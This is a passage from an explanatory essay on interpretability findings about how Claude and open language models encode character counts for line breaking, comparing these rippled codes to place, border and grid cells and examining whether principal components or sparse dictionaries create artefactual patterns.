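(cos x, sin x) → (cos(x + s), sin(x + s))

(cos 2x, sin 2x) → (cos 2(x + s), sin 2(x + s))

On the circle of 150 counts, a shift of 8 characters rotates the first plane by 19.2° and the second by 38.4°. If the widths use the same code, the score for count x and width y is K(x + 8 − y), which peaks when the width is exactly 8 more than the count. The second angle must be twice the first, because rotating both planes by 19.2° would shift the first pair of coordinates by 8 characters and the second by only 4, and the result would not be the code for any count.

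Ringing also affects these scores, so a head gives a small positive score to some widths far from the match. Softmax removes most of this interference. If the head multiplies the similarities by 10, a match scores 10 and a rebound of 0.2 scores 2, so softmax gives the match about 3,000 times as much weight.

Most curves don't allow a single linear map that moves every count forward by 8. A linear map on six dimensions is fixed by where it sends six independent vectors, so choosing a map that moves six of the counts forward by 8 also determines where it sends the other 144. On an irregular curve, those would generally land off the curve. *Actionable Neural Representations* (Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how brains represent position, proves a stronger result. If every shift on a circle must have one matrix that carries it out from any starting point, the only possible codes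 are linear mixtures of sines and cosines with whole-number frequencies.

The rule is looser for a line, where the code (1, x, x²) also allows every shift because (x + s)² = x² + 2sx + s². But its last entry is 22,500 for a count of 150, so its vectors get much longer as the count grows, as they do in the one-dimensional code. Sines and cosines allow the shift while keeping all the vectors the same length.

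Claude's code only approximates this form. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components explain at most 10% less of the variance in the count curve than the same number of principal components. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance, so six Fourier components should capture at least about 85%.

Gurnee and colleagues link the shortfall to dilation, the widening of the features' ranges at higher counts. As the count rises, the curve moves less per character, so a fixed rotation covers more characters. In the extreme case where the angle grows with the logarithm of the count, a rotation that takes 40 to 48 would also take 100 to 120. The query and key matrices can do more than rotate, so a boundary head may partly correct for this.

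### Ripples without a twist

Gurnee and colleagues also produced a rippled curve without building any waves into it. They simulated 100 points confined to a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repelled all the others. They joined the sequence into a loop so that it had no ends. They chose a range of six to match the error of the probes on Claude, but in their printed formula the force becomes repulsive beyond the third neighbour, so the exact figure is uncertain.

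The points settled into a curve that rippled when projected into three dimensions, and the similarities between points showed two rings. A narrower range of attraction, or more dimensions, produced more curvature and more ringing. With many points and a very narrow range, the result approaches a space-filling curve. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball. The simulation sometimes got stuck in a poor arrangement, but widening the range of attraction and then narrowing it again usually fixed this.

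So crowding many points into a few dimensions is enough to produce ripples and ringing, but not the twist. Gurnee and colleagues point out that curves like the simulated ones generally have no linear map that slides them along themselves. A model could therefore have a rippled curve for some quantity and still be unable to compare two values of that quantity the way the boundary heads do. Evidence that a model makes such comparisons has to come from the attention heads themselves.

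### What "optimal" means here

Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled codes as optimal, but the mathematics supports only a narrow version of this claim. If the similarity between counts should follow a given pattern and errors on all pairs matter equally, the largest Fourier terms give the closest fit to that pattern in a limited number of dimensions. The simulation produces a similar shape by minimising a different quantity.

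Neither result proves that training must find this code. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token correctly and never specifies how similar the vectors for 42 and 43 should be. Errors also matter more near the end of a line, where being off by one character can change the answer, than near the start, where being off by five does no harm. Another code could do better if the model used more dimensions or compared counts differently.

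Experiments with small trained networks offer only limited support. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes a toy problem in which features lie around a circle and each responds to angles within a fixed distance of its own position. When the researchers varied this distance, the network sometimes broke the circle into discrete groups. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the grouping at the smallest distance might be a training failure rather than the best solution.

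Karkada and colleagues derive the same shape from how often words appear near each other in text, without assuming any need for resolution. Principal component analysis can also produce oscillations by itself. A rippled plot is therefore consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' account but does not establish it.

### Which other quantities should have a curved code?

The argument depends on the range of a quantity relative to the resolution that the model needs. In the equal-weight code, the similarity first reaches zero at one fifth of the circle when there are five dimensions, at one seventh when there are seven, and so on. The number of dimensions is therefore roughly

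range ÷ distance at which two values should stop looking alike

For 150 counts and a distance of 30, this gives five. If the distance is 10, it gives 15. A model that must separate values finely over a wide range in only a few dimensions should therefore bend the code, which produces some ringing. A quantity with only a few values doesn't create this pressure, because the model could give each value its own direction using few dimensions, or place them all along a gentle arc.

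Claude's other quantities in the line-breaking task mostly follow this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues studied the estimate of characters remaining up to 40 and found that it mostly fits in two dimensions, which they attribute to its smaller range. But a small range doesn't guarantee a simple code. Token lengths in the model's lookup table have an even smaller range, yet they form a rippled circle, and the first three components capture only 70% of the variance.

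The prediction would fail if a model finely separated many values of a quantity along a straight line in a few dimensions. For a fair test, researchers have to work out from the task how finely the model needs to separate values before they look at its representation. Otherwise they could explain away any straight line by saying the model did not need to be precise.

Even a successful prediction would cover only the first sense of reuse, a recurring shape.

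## How far does the likeness to biological cells go?

Gurnee and colleagues compare Claude's count features to place cells on a straight track and its boundary features to boundary cells, but say the analogies are imperfect. The comparison is also relevant to whether language models reuse these codes for other quantities, because neuroscientists have tested the same question about the brain's code for position.

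### Ranges that overlap and widen

Place cells and count features each respond over a limited range that overlaps with the ranges of others. The ranges of count features also widen at higher counts. This widening, called dilation, most closely resembles the perception of number. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size, so someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 can just tell 50 from 60. In 2004, Piazza, Izard and colleagues studied how the brain produces this pattern in *Tuning curves for approximate numerosity in the human intraparietal sulcus*. They repeatedly showed people 16 dots, or 32, until the response in this groove of the parietal cortex weakened, and occasionally showed a different number. How much the response recovered depended on the ratio between the two numbers, so a change from 16 to 24 had the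 same effect as a change from 32 to 48.

A unit that follows Weber's law has a bell-shaped tuning curve on a logarithmic scale:

r(n) = exp(−(ln n − ln p)² / 2σ²)

Here p is the unit's preferred number, and σ is the same for every unit. With σ = 0.25, a unit with p = 20 has at least half its maximum activity for numbers from 15 to 27. A unit with p = 80 does so from 60 to 107, a range four times as wide.

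Claude's features may widen more slowly than Weber's law predicts. The two features in the aluminum prompt have ranges of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Both are 20 characters wide, whereas the law would make the second about 24 wide. Their spacing also fits the law poorly. If the centre of each feature were 55/45 times the one before, ten features would cover only a sixfold range, such as 25 to 150, and no feature would cover lower counts. The ranges of the two features are rough, so the comparison is only suggestive.

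The rate of widening could help identify its cause. If each token added an independent error to the count, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so it would double on a line four times as long. A mistake about the average token length would instead produce an error proportional to the count, as in Weber's law. The widening could also arise because low counts are more common, since every line that reaches 100 characters has already passed 10, and a model with few dimensions to spare gains more by separating common values finely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest another factor, that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor.

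### Distance from an edge

Claude's boundary features respond at particular distances from the end of the line, whatever the line width. In 2008, Solstad, Boccara and colleagues described a biological counterpart in *Representation of geometric borders in the entorhinal cortex*. Fewer than a tenth of the cells they recorded were "border cells", which fired when a rat was close to a wall. These cells kept firing along the wall when the researchers stretched the enclosure, and they gained an extra firing field when the researchers inserted an extra wall.

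Border cells fire right beside a wall, so they correspond best to features for the last few characters of a line. Boundary vector cells, found in a nearby region called the subiculum, match the other features more closely. Each of these cells fires when a wall is at a certain distance in a certain direction.

A rat can see or touch a wall, whereas Claude has to infer where the line ends. So although the units in the two systems have similar tuning, they acquire it differently.

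### Neurons, directions and memory

A place cell is a single neuron, whereas a count feature is a direction that a trained dictionary picked out. In a standard transformer, one could rotate every residual stream vector in the same way, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same predictions, so the individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the firing rates of a group of neurons in this way would make no sense, because some of the rates would become negative.

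Dictionary training also favours units with limited ranges, because it penalises using many features at once. The division of the curve of mean activations into ten overlapping ranges comes from the dictionary, although the curve itself exists without one. Dictionaries of different sizes produce similar ranges, so the division is stable, but this does not prove that the ten directions function as separate units in the model.

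The two systems also differ in how they keep track of position. In many models of navigation, an animal updates its estimated position from its own speed and direction, which is called path integration. A network of neurons that excite one another can hold the estimate as a bump of activity and shift the bump as the animal moves. If the bump is in the wrong place, the error persists until a landmark corrects it.

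Claude has no such loop. For each token, the heads in layer 0 attend back to the newline and make a new estimate of the count. They use only the tokens' entries in the lookup table, so an error in one token's estimate can't affect the layer 0 estimate for the next. Later layers, however, can use the counts stored on earlier tokens. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, count features on both "also" and "called" influence the prediction, which is why Gurnee and colleagues changed both in their substitution test.

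Place cells also carry information in the timing of their spikes. As a rat crosses a cell's place field, the cell fires progressively earlier in each cycle of the hippocampal theta rhythm, which repeats several times per second. A count feature has one activation value per token and no comparable timing.

### A single bump from oscillating components

The principal components of Claude's count code oscillate, but so do those of an ordinary population of place cells, so oscillation doesn't by itself show that the code is grid-like. For example, if each place cell has one firing field, and these fields are identical in shape and size and evenly cover a circular track, the population's principal components are sines and cosines, as they are for counts on a circle.

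Some theories explain grid cells in this way. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs using non-negative principal component analysis* (2016), Dordek, Soudry and colleagues simulated a network that learns the principal components of place-cell activity. In two dimensions, the components formed square lattices. When the researchers prevented the connections from becoming negative, the components formed hexagonal lattices like those of grid cells.

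Grid-like codes can also produce place-like ones. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* describes earlier proposals in which place cells arise from a Fourier-like basis supplied by grid cells. The five-dimensional count code shows how periodic waves can add up to a localized response. Its similarity function K is a sum of such waves, but it has one tall peak and a rebound of only 0.2. A unit that responds only when K exceeds 0.25 would be active within about 24 characters of its preferred count and nowhere else.

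Something similar may happen in Claude. The probes for individual counts show ringing, but dictionary features apply a threshold, which can remove the weak rebounds and leave a single peak. In a grid-like code, one feature would respond about equally at counts such as 20, 50, 80 and 110, but none of the ten count features does this. Periodic codes for written numbers do occur in language models, so the architecture doesn't rule them out.

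In 2017, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed a different reason for the connection in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*. In their theory, a place cell's activity reflects how soon and how often the animal is likely to visit the cell's preferred place, and grid cells represent the principal components of this predictive code. Character counts only rise within a line, so a purely predictive feature for 50 would become more active as the count approached 50 and switch off just after it. But Claude's features rise and fall gradually on both sides of their peaks, so the theory doesn't explain their shape without a further assumption, such as noise in the count.

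### Does changing the line width cause remapping?

When a rat moves to a different enclosure, its place cells often "remap". In global remapping, cells gain, lose or move their firing fields, so two cells with neighbouring fields in one enclosure may have distant fields in the other. In rate remapping, the fields stay where they are, but the cells' firing rates within them change.

Line width could correspond to the enclosure. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that are active between roughly 20 and 45 characters. The first is active for every line width, the second is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the line's limit. At a count of 40, the first and second should therefore be active if the limit is 120, and the first and third if it is 45.

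This resembles rate remapping, because a change in context alters how active a feature is without moving its range. The second and third features can be described more simply as combining the count with other information, much as some of O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's first place units combined location with other information. Gurnee and colleagues treat the three features as a case of feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one feature into several more specialised ones. The split may therefore come from the dictionary as well as the model.

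Global remapping, in which each line width has its own arrangement of counts, would interfere with the boundary heads. Each head uses one fixed query matrix to shift the counts, which works across line widths only if a count of 40 has much the same code on a 45-character line as on a 120-character line. Claude could still have a separate arrangement for each width in directions that the boundary heads don't read.

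A method from mouse experiments could check this directly. *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* compares the activity of 438 hippocampal cells while mice foraged with their activity during a homing task in the same arena. For thousands of pairs of cells, it tests whether pairs with similar firing maps in one condition also have similar maps in the other. For Claude, researchers could measure the overlap between each pair of count features on 60-character lines and again on 120-character lines, because global remapping would change which pairs overlap.

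### Rats that navigate by sound

The best-known evidence that place and grid cells can represent a quantity other than space comes from *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit* (Aronov, Nevers and Tank, 2017). Rats pressed a joystick to raise the pitch of a tone from 2 kHz and had to release it while the pitch was between 15 and 22 kHz to get water. The pitch rose at a speed that varied between trials, so the rats could not succeed by waiting a fixed time. They released the joystick in the target range on 71% of trials.

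The researchers recorded 2,208 units in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and 1,164 in the medial entorhinal cortex. Activity varied significantly over the course of the task in 40% of the CA1 units and 51% of the entorhinal units. Many of these had distinct firing fields, which together covered the whole task and were densest around the press and release of the joystick. On slow trials, the sequence of fields stretched out in time, and some cells still fired at the same pitch regardless of how long the rat took to reach it.

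To find out whether these cells also represent space, Aronov and colleagues recorded some of them while the rats searched an enclosure for food.

| Cells recorded in both tasks | Number | Share active in the sound task |
|---|---|---|
| Place cells in CA1 | 295 | 25.1% |
| Other CA1 cells | 623 | 34.7% |
| Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex | 105 | 34.3% |
| Other entorhinal cells | 776 | 46.5% |

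The two tasks share neurons, but place cells are not especially likely to take part in the sound task. Of the place cells, 25% were active in it, compared with about 32% of all the CA1 cells in the table. How strongly a cell responded in one task was also almost unrelated to its response in the other. The same pool of neurons can therefore represent two quantities with largely unrelated arrangements, much as in global remapping.

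Some evidence suggests a deeper connection. Grid cells with widely spaced firing fields in the enclosure also had longer fields in the sound task, with a median of 1.36 seconds compared with 0.78 seconds for cells with the narrowest spacing. Aronov and colleagues infer that the two tasks use a common circuit mechanism. Of the three senses of reuse, they found a similar shape and shared parts, but they did not disrupt the circuit to test the third, whether the same computation supports both tasks.

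Many more cells responded to the sound when it mattered to the rat. When rats heard the same rising tones without doing the task, only 1.7% of 295 CA1 cells responded, compared with 31.1% during the task. In two other rats, which did not control the tones but received a reward after each one, 20.2% of 248 cells responded.

According to the review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, only 5.5% of CA1 cells and 9.4% of entorhinal cells were tuned to a particular pitch, far below the headline figures. The others responded more broadly or to events such as the press and release.

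Space is also hard to exclude as an explanation. In *Spatial tuning and brain state account for dorsal hippocampal CA1 activity* (2016), Shan, Lubenov and colleagues trained rats to blink in response to a tone. The CA1 cells they studied were all place cells, and none responded to the tone while the rat was moving. When the rat was inactive, a tone could wake it up and restart the firing normal for its location, which looked like a response to the tone. Aronov's first three rats occasionally moved their heads while using the joystick, so the next six had to keep their noses in a port. That reduces the problem of movement, but *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* points out that higher pitches are implicitly associated with higher places. The overlap could therefore reflect a specific link between pitch and space instead of a code for any quantity.

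### Grid-like signals in abstract spaces

In humans, most evidence for non-spatial grid codes comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of the activity of many neurons. The method relies on the shape of the grid. Neighbouring grid cells share the same three axes, 60° apart, so their combined activity should depend on whether a person is moving along an axis or between two:

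signal(θ) = b + A · cos 6(θ − φ)

Here θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the grid, b is the average signal, and A is the strength of the effect. With φ at 10°, the signal peaks at 10°, 70° and 130° and dips halfway between them. Researchers can estimate φ from half the data and test for the pattern in the other half.

In *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) applied this test to pictures of birds with different neck and leg lengths. The two lengths define a two-dimensional space, and a bird that gradually changes shape follows a path through it. Participants first learned which Christmas symbols went with certain birds. In the scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol they would reach. The fMRI signal varied with the direction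 of change in the sixfold pattern, in brain regions that overlapped with those active in spatial navigation. Constantinescu and colleagues found the same signal in sessions more than a week apart.

Other researchers have reported such signals for smells, social hierarchies and time. Most of this evidence for grid cells is indirect, as the review *The hearing hippocampus* notes. In a recent study, *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026), participants followed paths through a space of emotions defined by pleasantness and intensity, shown as changing faces or sequences of phrases. The signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had sixfold symmetry, and the pattern generalised between faces and phrases.

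Not every study has found a grid-like signal. In *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) had 22 Italian speakers listen to 30 artificial vowel glides, each moving in a different direction through a two-dimensional space of resonant frequencies. Scalp electrodes showed no dominant symmetry of any order, and the responses seemed to follow familiar phonetic features. However, scalp electrodes detect activity in deep brain regions poorly, so they could have missed a grid-like signal there.

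Even a clear signal doesn't establish that people use the code. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps but lags rapid behavioral transfer* reports that when participants had to apply what they knew to a rotated version of a task, their behaviour adapted before the grid-like signal did, so the signal changed too late to explain their initial success.

None of these tests applies directly to Claude's character count, which varies along only one dimension and has no directions to compare.

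### Networks trained to navigate

Artificial networks offer another way to study where these codes come from. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a recurrent network to use a simulated rat's speed and turning to predict the activity of simulated place cells and cells that signal head direction. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like firing, which suggested that grid cells are a natural way to keep track of position.

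Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks, and nearly all learned to track position, but only about a tenth developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended on details of the simulated place cells that the modellers had chosen as training targets. When grids did appear, the width chosen for those place cells set the grid spacing.

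Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that an existing theory already predicted which choices would produce grids, so the failures under other choices were expected. The theory resembles the argument from principal components, because the network has to reproduce place-cell patterns with units whose activity can't be negative. It explains why the choices matter in the models, but doesn't show whether the brain meets the same conditions.

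Some newer models don't train separate networks for place cells and grid cells. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) presents a model that develops both under an objective similar to next-token prediction, with place cells dominating in some settings. The model also reproduces several findings from animals, including how both cell types respond when researchers remove a wall, and how place cells appear before grid cells during development.

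The main objection to these models doesn't apply to Claude's count code, because nobody trained Claude to reproduce place cells. A related concern does apply to the analysis, since Gurnee and colleagues picked their ten features partly for their smooth tuning curves, so the curves' tidiness is unsurprising. The causal tests are less open to this concern because they used the mean activations for each count, not the selected features.

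There is also a formal link between attention and models of hippocampal memory. Suppose a memory stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key k and a value v, by adding their products into one matrix, M = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Presenting a query q then retrieves

Mq = Σ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

which is a sum of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. An attention head does the same thing, except that it passes the matches through softmax first. In 2022, Whittington, Warren and Behrens developed this connection in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*. They showed that a transformer closely resembles an existing model of the hippocampus if its position codes are learned and updated step by step as an agent moves. When they trained such a transformer on spatial tasks, it developed place-like and grid-like units.

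A language model like Claude lacks the step-by-step update. The nearest equivalent to a movement in line breaking is the length of a token, and Claude adds up these lengths by attending to the tokens. The formal link therefore gives no reason to expect grid-like units in Claude's count code.

### "Hippocampal-like" geometry in language models

More recently, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, claimed a similarity involving a different property of the hippocampus. They gave people and language models four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", and asked them to answer "left" or "right" to each. Two hidden rules assigned opposite answers to every word, and the active rule changed without warning. Someone who understands this can infer from one mistake that the rule has changed and reverse their answers for all the other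 words.

Zeng and Wang compared the internal states of open-weight models in sessions with and without this kind of inference. They trained a linear classifier to identify the current rule from activations for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was 85% in sessions with inference and 75% in those without. The direction that separated the rules was also more consistent from word to word in sessions with inference. The models' geometry is called "hippocampal-like" because earlier recordings from the human hippocampus had shown similar geometry during inference.

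The models matched the brain only partly. Before a new word appeared, a classifier could identify the rule about 90% of the time in the models, even in sessions without inference. In the human recordings, the abstract code at this stage appeared mostly in sessions with inference. Zeng and Wang suggest that the models have an advantage because the full history of the task remains in their input.

They also tested whether the geometry matters. Training base models to make the directions more parallel, without training them on the task's sequences, raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%. This supports a causal role for the geometry, but less directly than substituting one activation for another, because retraining can change much else in a model. The result also has little bearing on place-like codes, because the rule has only two values and so can't show whether units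 respond to limited, overlapping ranges.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found a kind of cognitive map that doesn't use coordinates. They tested 11 open-weight models on relationships such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". When they replaced the activations for "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt in which Eve's mother was Daisy, the models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The models therefore represented a person's place in the family separately from the name, and could attach a new name to that place.

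This structure is reusable, but it differs from a place-like code. Qin and colleagues found that models mostly stored the stated relationships as separate links between pairs and combined them only when a question required it. In the age comparisons, a model could instead have placed all three people along one scale and read any comparison from their positions.

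## Does the finding survive other models and other methods of analysis?

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have to check the count code in open models. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech published such a check in February 2026 as a web article, without peer review. They found that other models track the count too. Their work also raises the question of how much of the code's shape comes from the methods of analysis, since both principal components and sparse dictionaries can themselves create patterns.

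### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech selected 1,000 web documents without newlines, wrapped them into lines of at most 150 characters, and checked how often each model predicted a newline where a line ended. Some models' vocabularies merge a newline with spaces or other characters, so T-Tech counted any predicted token that contained a newline as correct. For seven models, T-Tech also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the character count, and calculated the principal components of the mean vectors at the layer where the probe did best.

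| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe R² | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across sizes | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |

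Size alone doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model has about 1.5 billion parameters and predicted 19.7% of the newlines, while Pythia-410m, with 410 million, predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. This is plausible, because Pythia's training set includes source code, emails and court opinions, whereas GPT-2 learned from web pages. But the two models also represent token positions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

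The accuracy figures cover only the places where a line did end, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%. T-Tech reports that the stronger models' newline probability lines up with the line ends, but doesn't report how often the models predict a newline where the line continues. The figures can also understate how well a model counts, since a model with a perfect count can still miss a newline if it predicts the wrong next word.

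### How well the probes read the count

All seven probes did worse than the one on Claude, which had an R² of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, their standard deviation is about 43, and the typical error of a probe is

43 × √(1 − R²)

This gives an error of about 5 characters for Claude, 16 for Gemma-2-9B, 20 for Llama-3.1-8B and 35 for GPT-2. An error of 16 characters is far too large for placing line breaks, yet Gemma-2-9B predicted most of them, so the model must have better information than this probe extracts. It might represent the count on a curve that a single weighted sum reads badly, or keep a separate, more precise estimate of the characters remaining.

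The probe results also don't match how well the models predict newlines. Pythia-160m had a much higher R² than Gemma-3-4B but predicted only 36.1% of the newlines, while every Gemma-3 model predicted at least 63.9%. A classifier with one output per count, like the one Gurnee and colleagues trained on Claude, would be a fairer test because it doesn't require the counts to lie along a line.

The share of variance in three components measures something different. T-Tech averaged the vectors at each count before computing it, which removes most of the variation between tokens with the same count. Gemma-3-4B's figure of 98.2% therefore means that the averages lie close to a three-dimensional space, not that the count is easy to read from a single token.

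The open models' best layer was never among the first two, whereas Claude's count was already accurate after its first two layers. The open models may count by a different method, but the same method could also produce a late best layer, because Claude's count also sharpens over several layers. The best layer would then be late even if most of the count were present at the start. Finding out how the open models count would require analyzing their attention heads, which T-Tech did not attempt. As a starting point, Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

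### Features with a single peak

T-Tech then looked for place-like features in three models, using sparse dictionaries trained and released by other researchers. It averaged each feature's activity at every count and ranked the features by how much this average varied from count to count. Some of the top features had hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at about 62 characters, and one in Gemma-2-9B at about 69. The peaks of the 20 highest-ranked features covered almost the whole line.

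The spread of peaks is weak evidence by itself, because T-Tech also found it in GPT-2, which can barely predict line breaks. GPT-2's tuning curves were less clean, and more of them peaked near the ends of the line. The shapes of the curves therefore distinguish the models better than the positions of the peaks do.

T-Tech also projected the mean vectors onto the space spanned by the selected features. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the projected curve nearly matched the original in the first five principal components. This test is weaker than the one Gurnee and colleagues ran on Claude, which rebuilt the curve from the features' activities. A projection uses only the features' directions, so it could reproduce the curve even if the features' tuning curves were poor.

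A larger problem with the design is that every line had the same 150-character limit, so a count of 62 always meant that 88 characters remained. A feature that peaks at 62 could be tracking either quantity. Claude has separate codes for the two, which Gurnee and colleagues could tell apart because they used 28 line widths. Rewrapping T-Tech's documents at 80 characters would show which quantity this feature tracks. If it tracks the count, it should still peak at 62, but if it tracks the space remaining, it should not activate, because an 80-character line never has 88 characters left.

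T-Tech did not edit any activations to see whether the predictions changed. The best causal evidence from these models is still the ablation in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, at the layer of Llama-3.1-8B where T-Tech's probe worked best. The evidence for the other open models shows that they contain the count, but not that they use it.

### A period that matches the window

T-Tech's most surprising number is a period of about 155 characters. In the plane of the first two principal components, each count's mean vector has an angle around the centre, like the hand of a clock. T-Tech fitted a straight line to the angle θ as the count p increases:

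θ(p) = ωp + b

The period is then 360° divided by the size of ω. It came to 154.7 characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B, 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.983 for Llama. Taken literally, this would be a periodic code in which the main components of the count repeat every 155 characters.

But T-Tech's lines were 150 characters long, and three different models had a period suspiciously close to that length. T-Tech notes the match. Principal component analysis can produce such a period in data that has none. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that the method optimises particular statistical properties of the data, which may not lead to the most intuitive explanation. They were commenting on work by Shinn, who described "phantom oscillations" in principal components.

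A random path shows how this happens. Suppose that each time the count rises by one, the model's vector takes a small step in a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The only order in this path is that neighbouring counts have similar vectors. Over a window of N counts, the position along the kth principal component is nevertheless close to a cosine:

PCₖ(p) ≈ (c/k) · cos(πkp/N)

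where c sets the overall size. The first component goes through half a wave over the window, and the second goes through a full wave. Plotted against each other, they form an arc around the centre, and the angle changes steadily enough to look like a rotation.

With a window of 150 characters, applying T-Tech's fit to these two cosines gives a period of about 184 characters and an R² of 0.98. If the two components have equal size, the period is about 170 and the R² is 0.99. GPT-2's period falls between these two. The other three models have somewhat shorter periods, closer to the 150 expected from a loop that closes exactly once. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the rotation is real.

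The angle for Llama also behaves more like an arc than a steady rotation. It changed by an average of 1.94° per character, or about 290° over the window, whereas a period of 154.7 would imply almost 350°. The two figures would agree if the angle changed at a constant rate, but they differ when it changes faster in the middle of the window than at the ends, as it does for the two cosines.

Even a random path has most of its variance in a few components, with about 83% in the first three and about 91% in the first six. GPT-2's 78.8% is below both figures. The stronger models reach 94% to 98%, which shows that their curves are smoother than a random path, but not that they repeat.

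Rewrapping the text at 80 characters would test whether the fitted period depends on the window, but a shorter fitted period would not rule out a true period of 155. With that period, 80 characters would cover only about half a circle, and principal component analysis measures angles from the centre of the data, not the centre of the full circle. The fit would give about 100 characters for a true half circle, compared with 91 to 98 for the cosines, so the two would be hard to tell apart.

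Longer lines would better test whether the period is real. If it is 155 characters, lines of 300 characters would produce almost two full turns, and the fit would still give about 155. An artefact of the window length would stretch to a single turn over the longer window, giving a period of 310 or more. This test requires a model that can count to 300 characters.

The same caution applies to the helix in Gurnee and colleagues' plots of Claude, since they also used principal components. It applies less strongly to ringing. For the random path, the similarity between two counts, measured after subtracting the overall mean, falls steadily with distance and stays below zero once it turns negative. Claude's similarities rise above zero again, so smoothness alone doesn't explain them. T-Tech plotted projections and angles, not similarities, so its results don't show whether the open models' codes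 also ring.

### Does the dictionary create the tiles?

The other worry is that the method of analysis may create the features. A sparse dictionary allows no negative activations and penalises using many features at once, so it might cut any smooth curve into overlapping ranges, or "tiles", even if the model has no units that correspond to them.

Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, studied a mathematical version of this effect. They wanted to explain why neurons such as place cells respond to limited ranges. In their model, a network turns each input x into a list of activities y so that similar inputs get similar activities. It minimises the sum of

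(xₜ · xₛ − α − yₜ · yₛ)²

over all pairs of inputs, where α is a threshold for counting two inputs as similar. If α is zero and the activities can be negative, the best solution is to project the inputs onto their principal components. For inputs evenly spaced around a circle, this gives a sine and a cosine.

Forbidding negative activities changes the result. Two dissimilar inputs should have activities whose inner product is close to zero. With positive and negative numbers, the terms of the inner product can cancel. With numbers that are zero or positive, they can't, so the two inputs have to activate different units. For a simplified version of the objective, Sengupta and colleagues found that each unit on the circle should have the tuning curve

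u(θ) = A · max(0, cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ)

Here φ is the angle at which the unit is most active, ψ is how far its active range extends on either side, and A sets the height of its response. The response is the top of a cosine wave, with everything below a certain level cut off. If 150 counts lie on the circle and ψ is 36°, the unit for a count of 45 is active between 30 and 60 and inactive otherwise. The input consists only of a sine and a cosine, so the single bump arises because activities can't be negative.

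Simulations by Sengupta and colleagues produced the same shape. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) tested a related network that learns from one input at a time, using data that included an unevenly sampled ring. The network's units also divided the shapes in the data into local ranges.

These networks preserve similarities, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct its input. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested sparse autoencoders on points around a circle. Each feature became active on one arc. Four features, two for each axis, are enough to reconstruct every point, but autoencoders with 8 or 24 features divided the circle into smaller arcs and achieved a slightly lower loss.

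The reason is the penalty on activity. Suppose the dictionary reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest features, and the penalty is the sum of their activities. A point that coincides with a feature costs 1, and a point between two features costs more. If neighbouring features are an angle δ apart (in radians), the average cost is

2 tan(δ/2) / δ

The penalty is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Adding features always lowers it, but by less each time. A dictionary can therefore tile a circle with features even when the data isn't divided that way.

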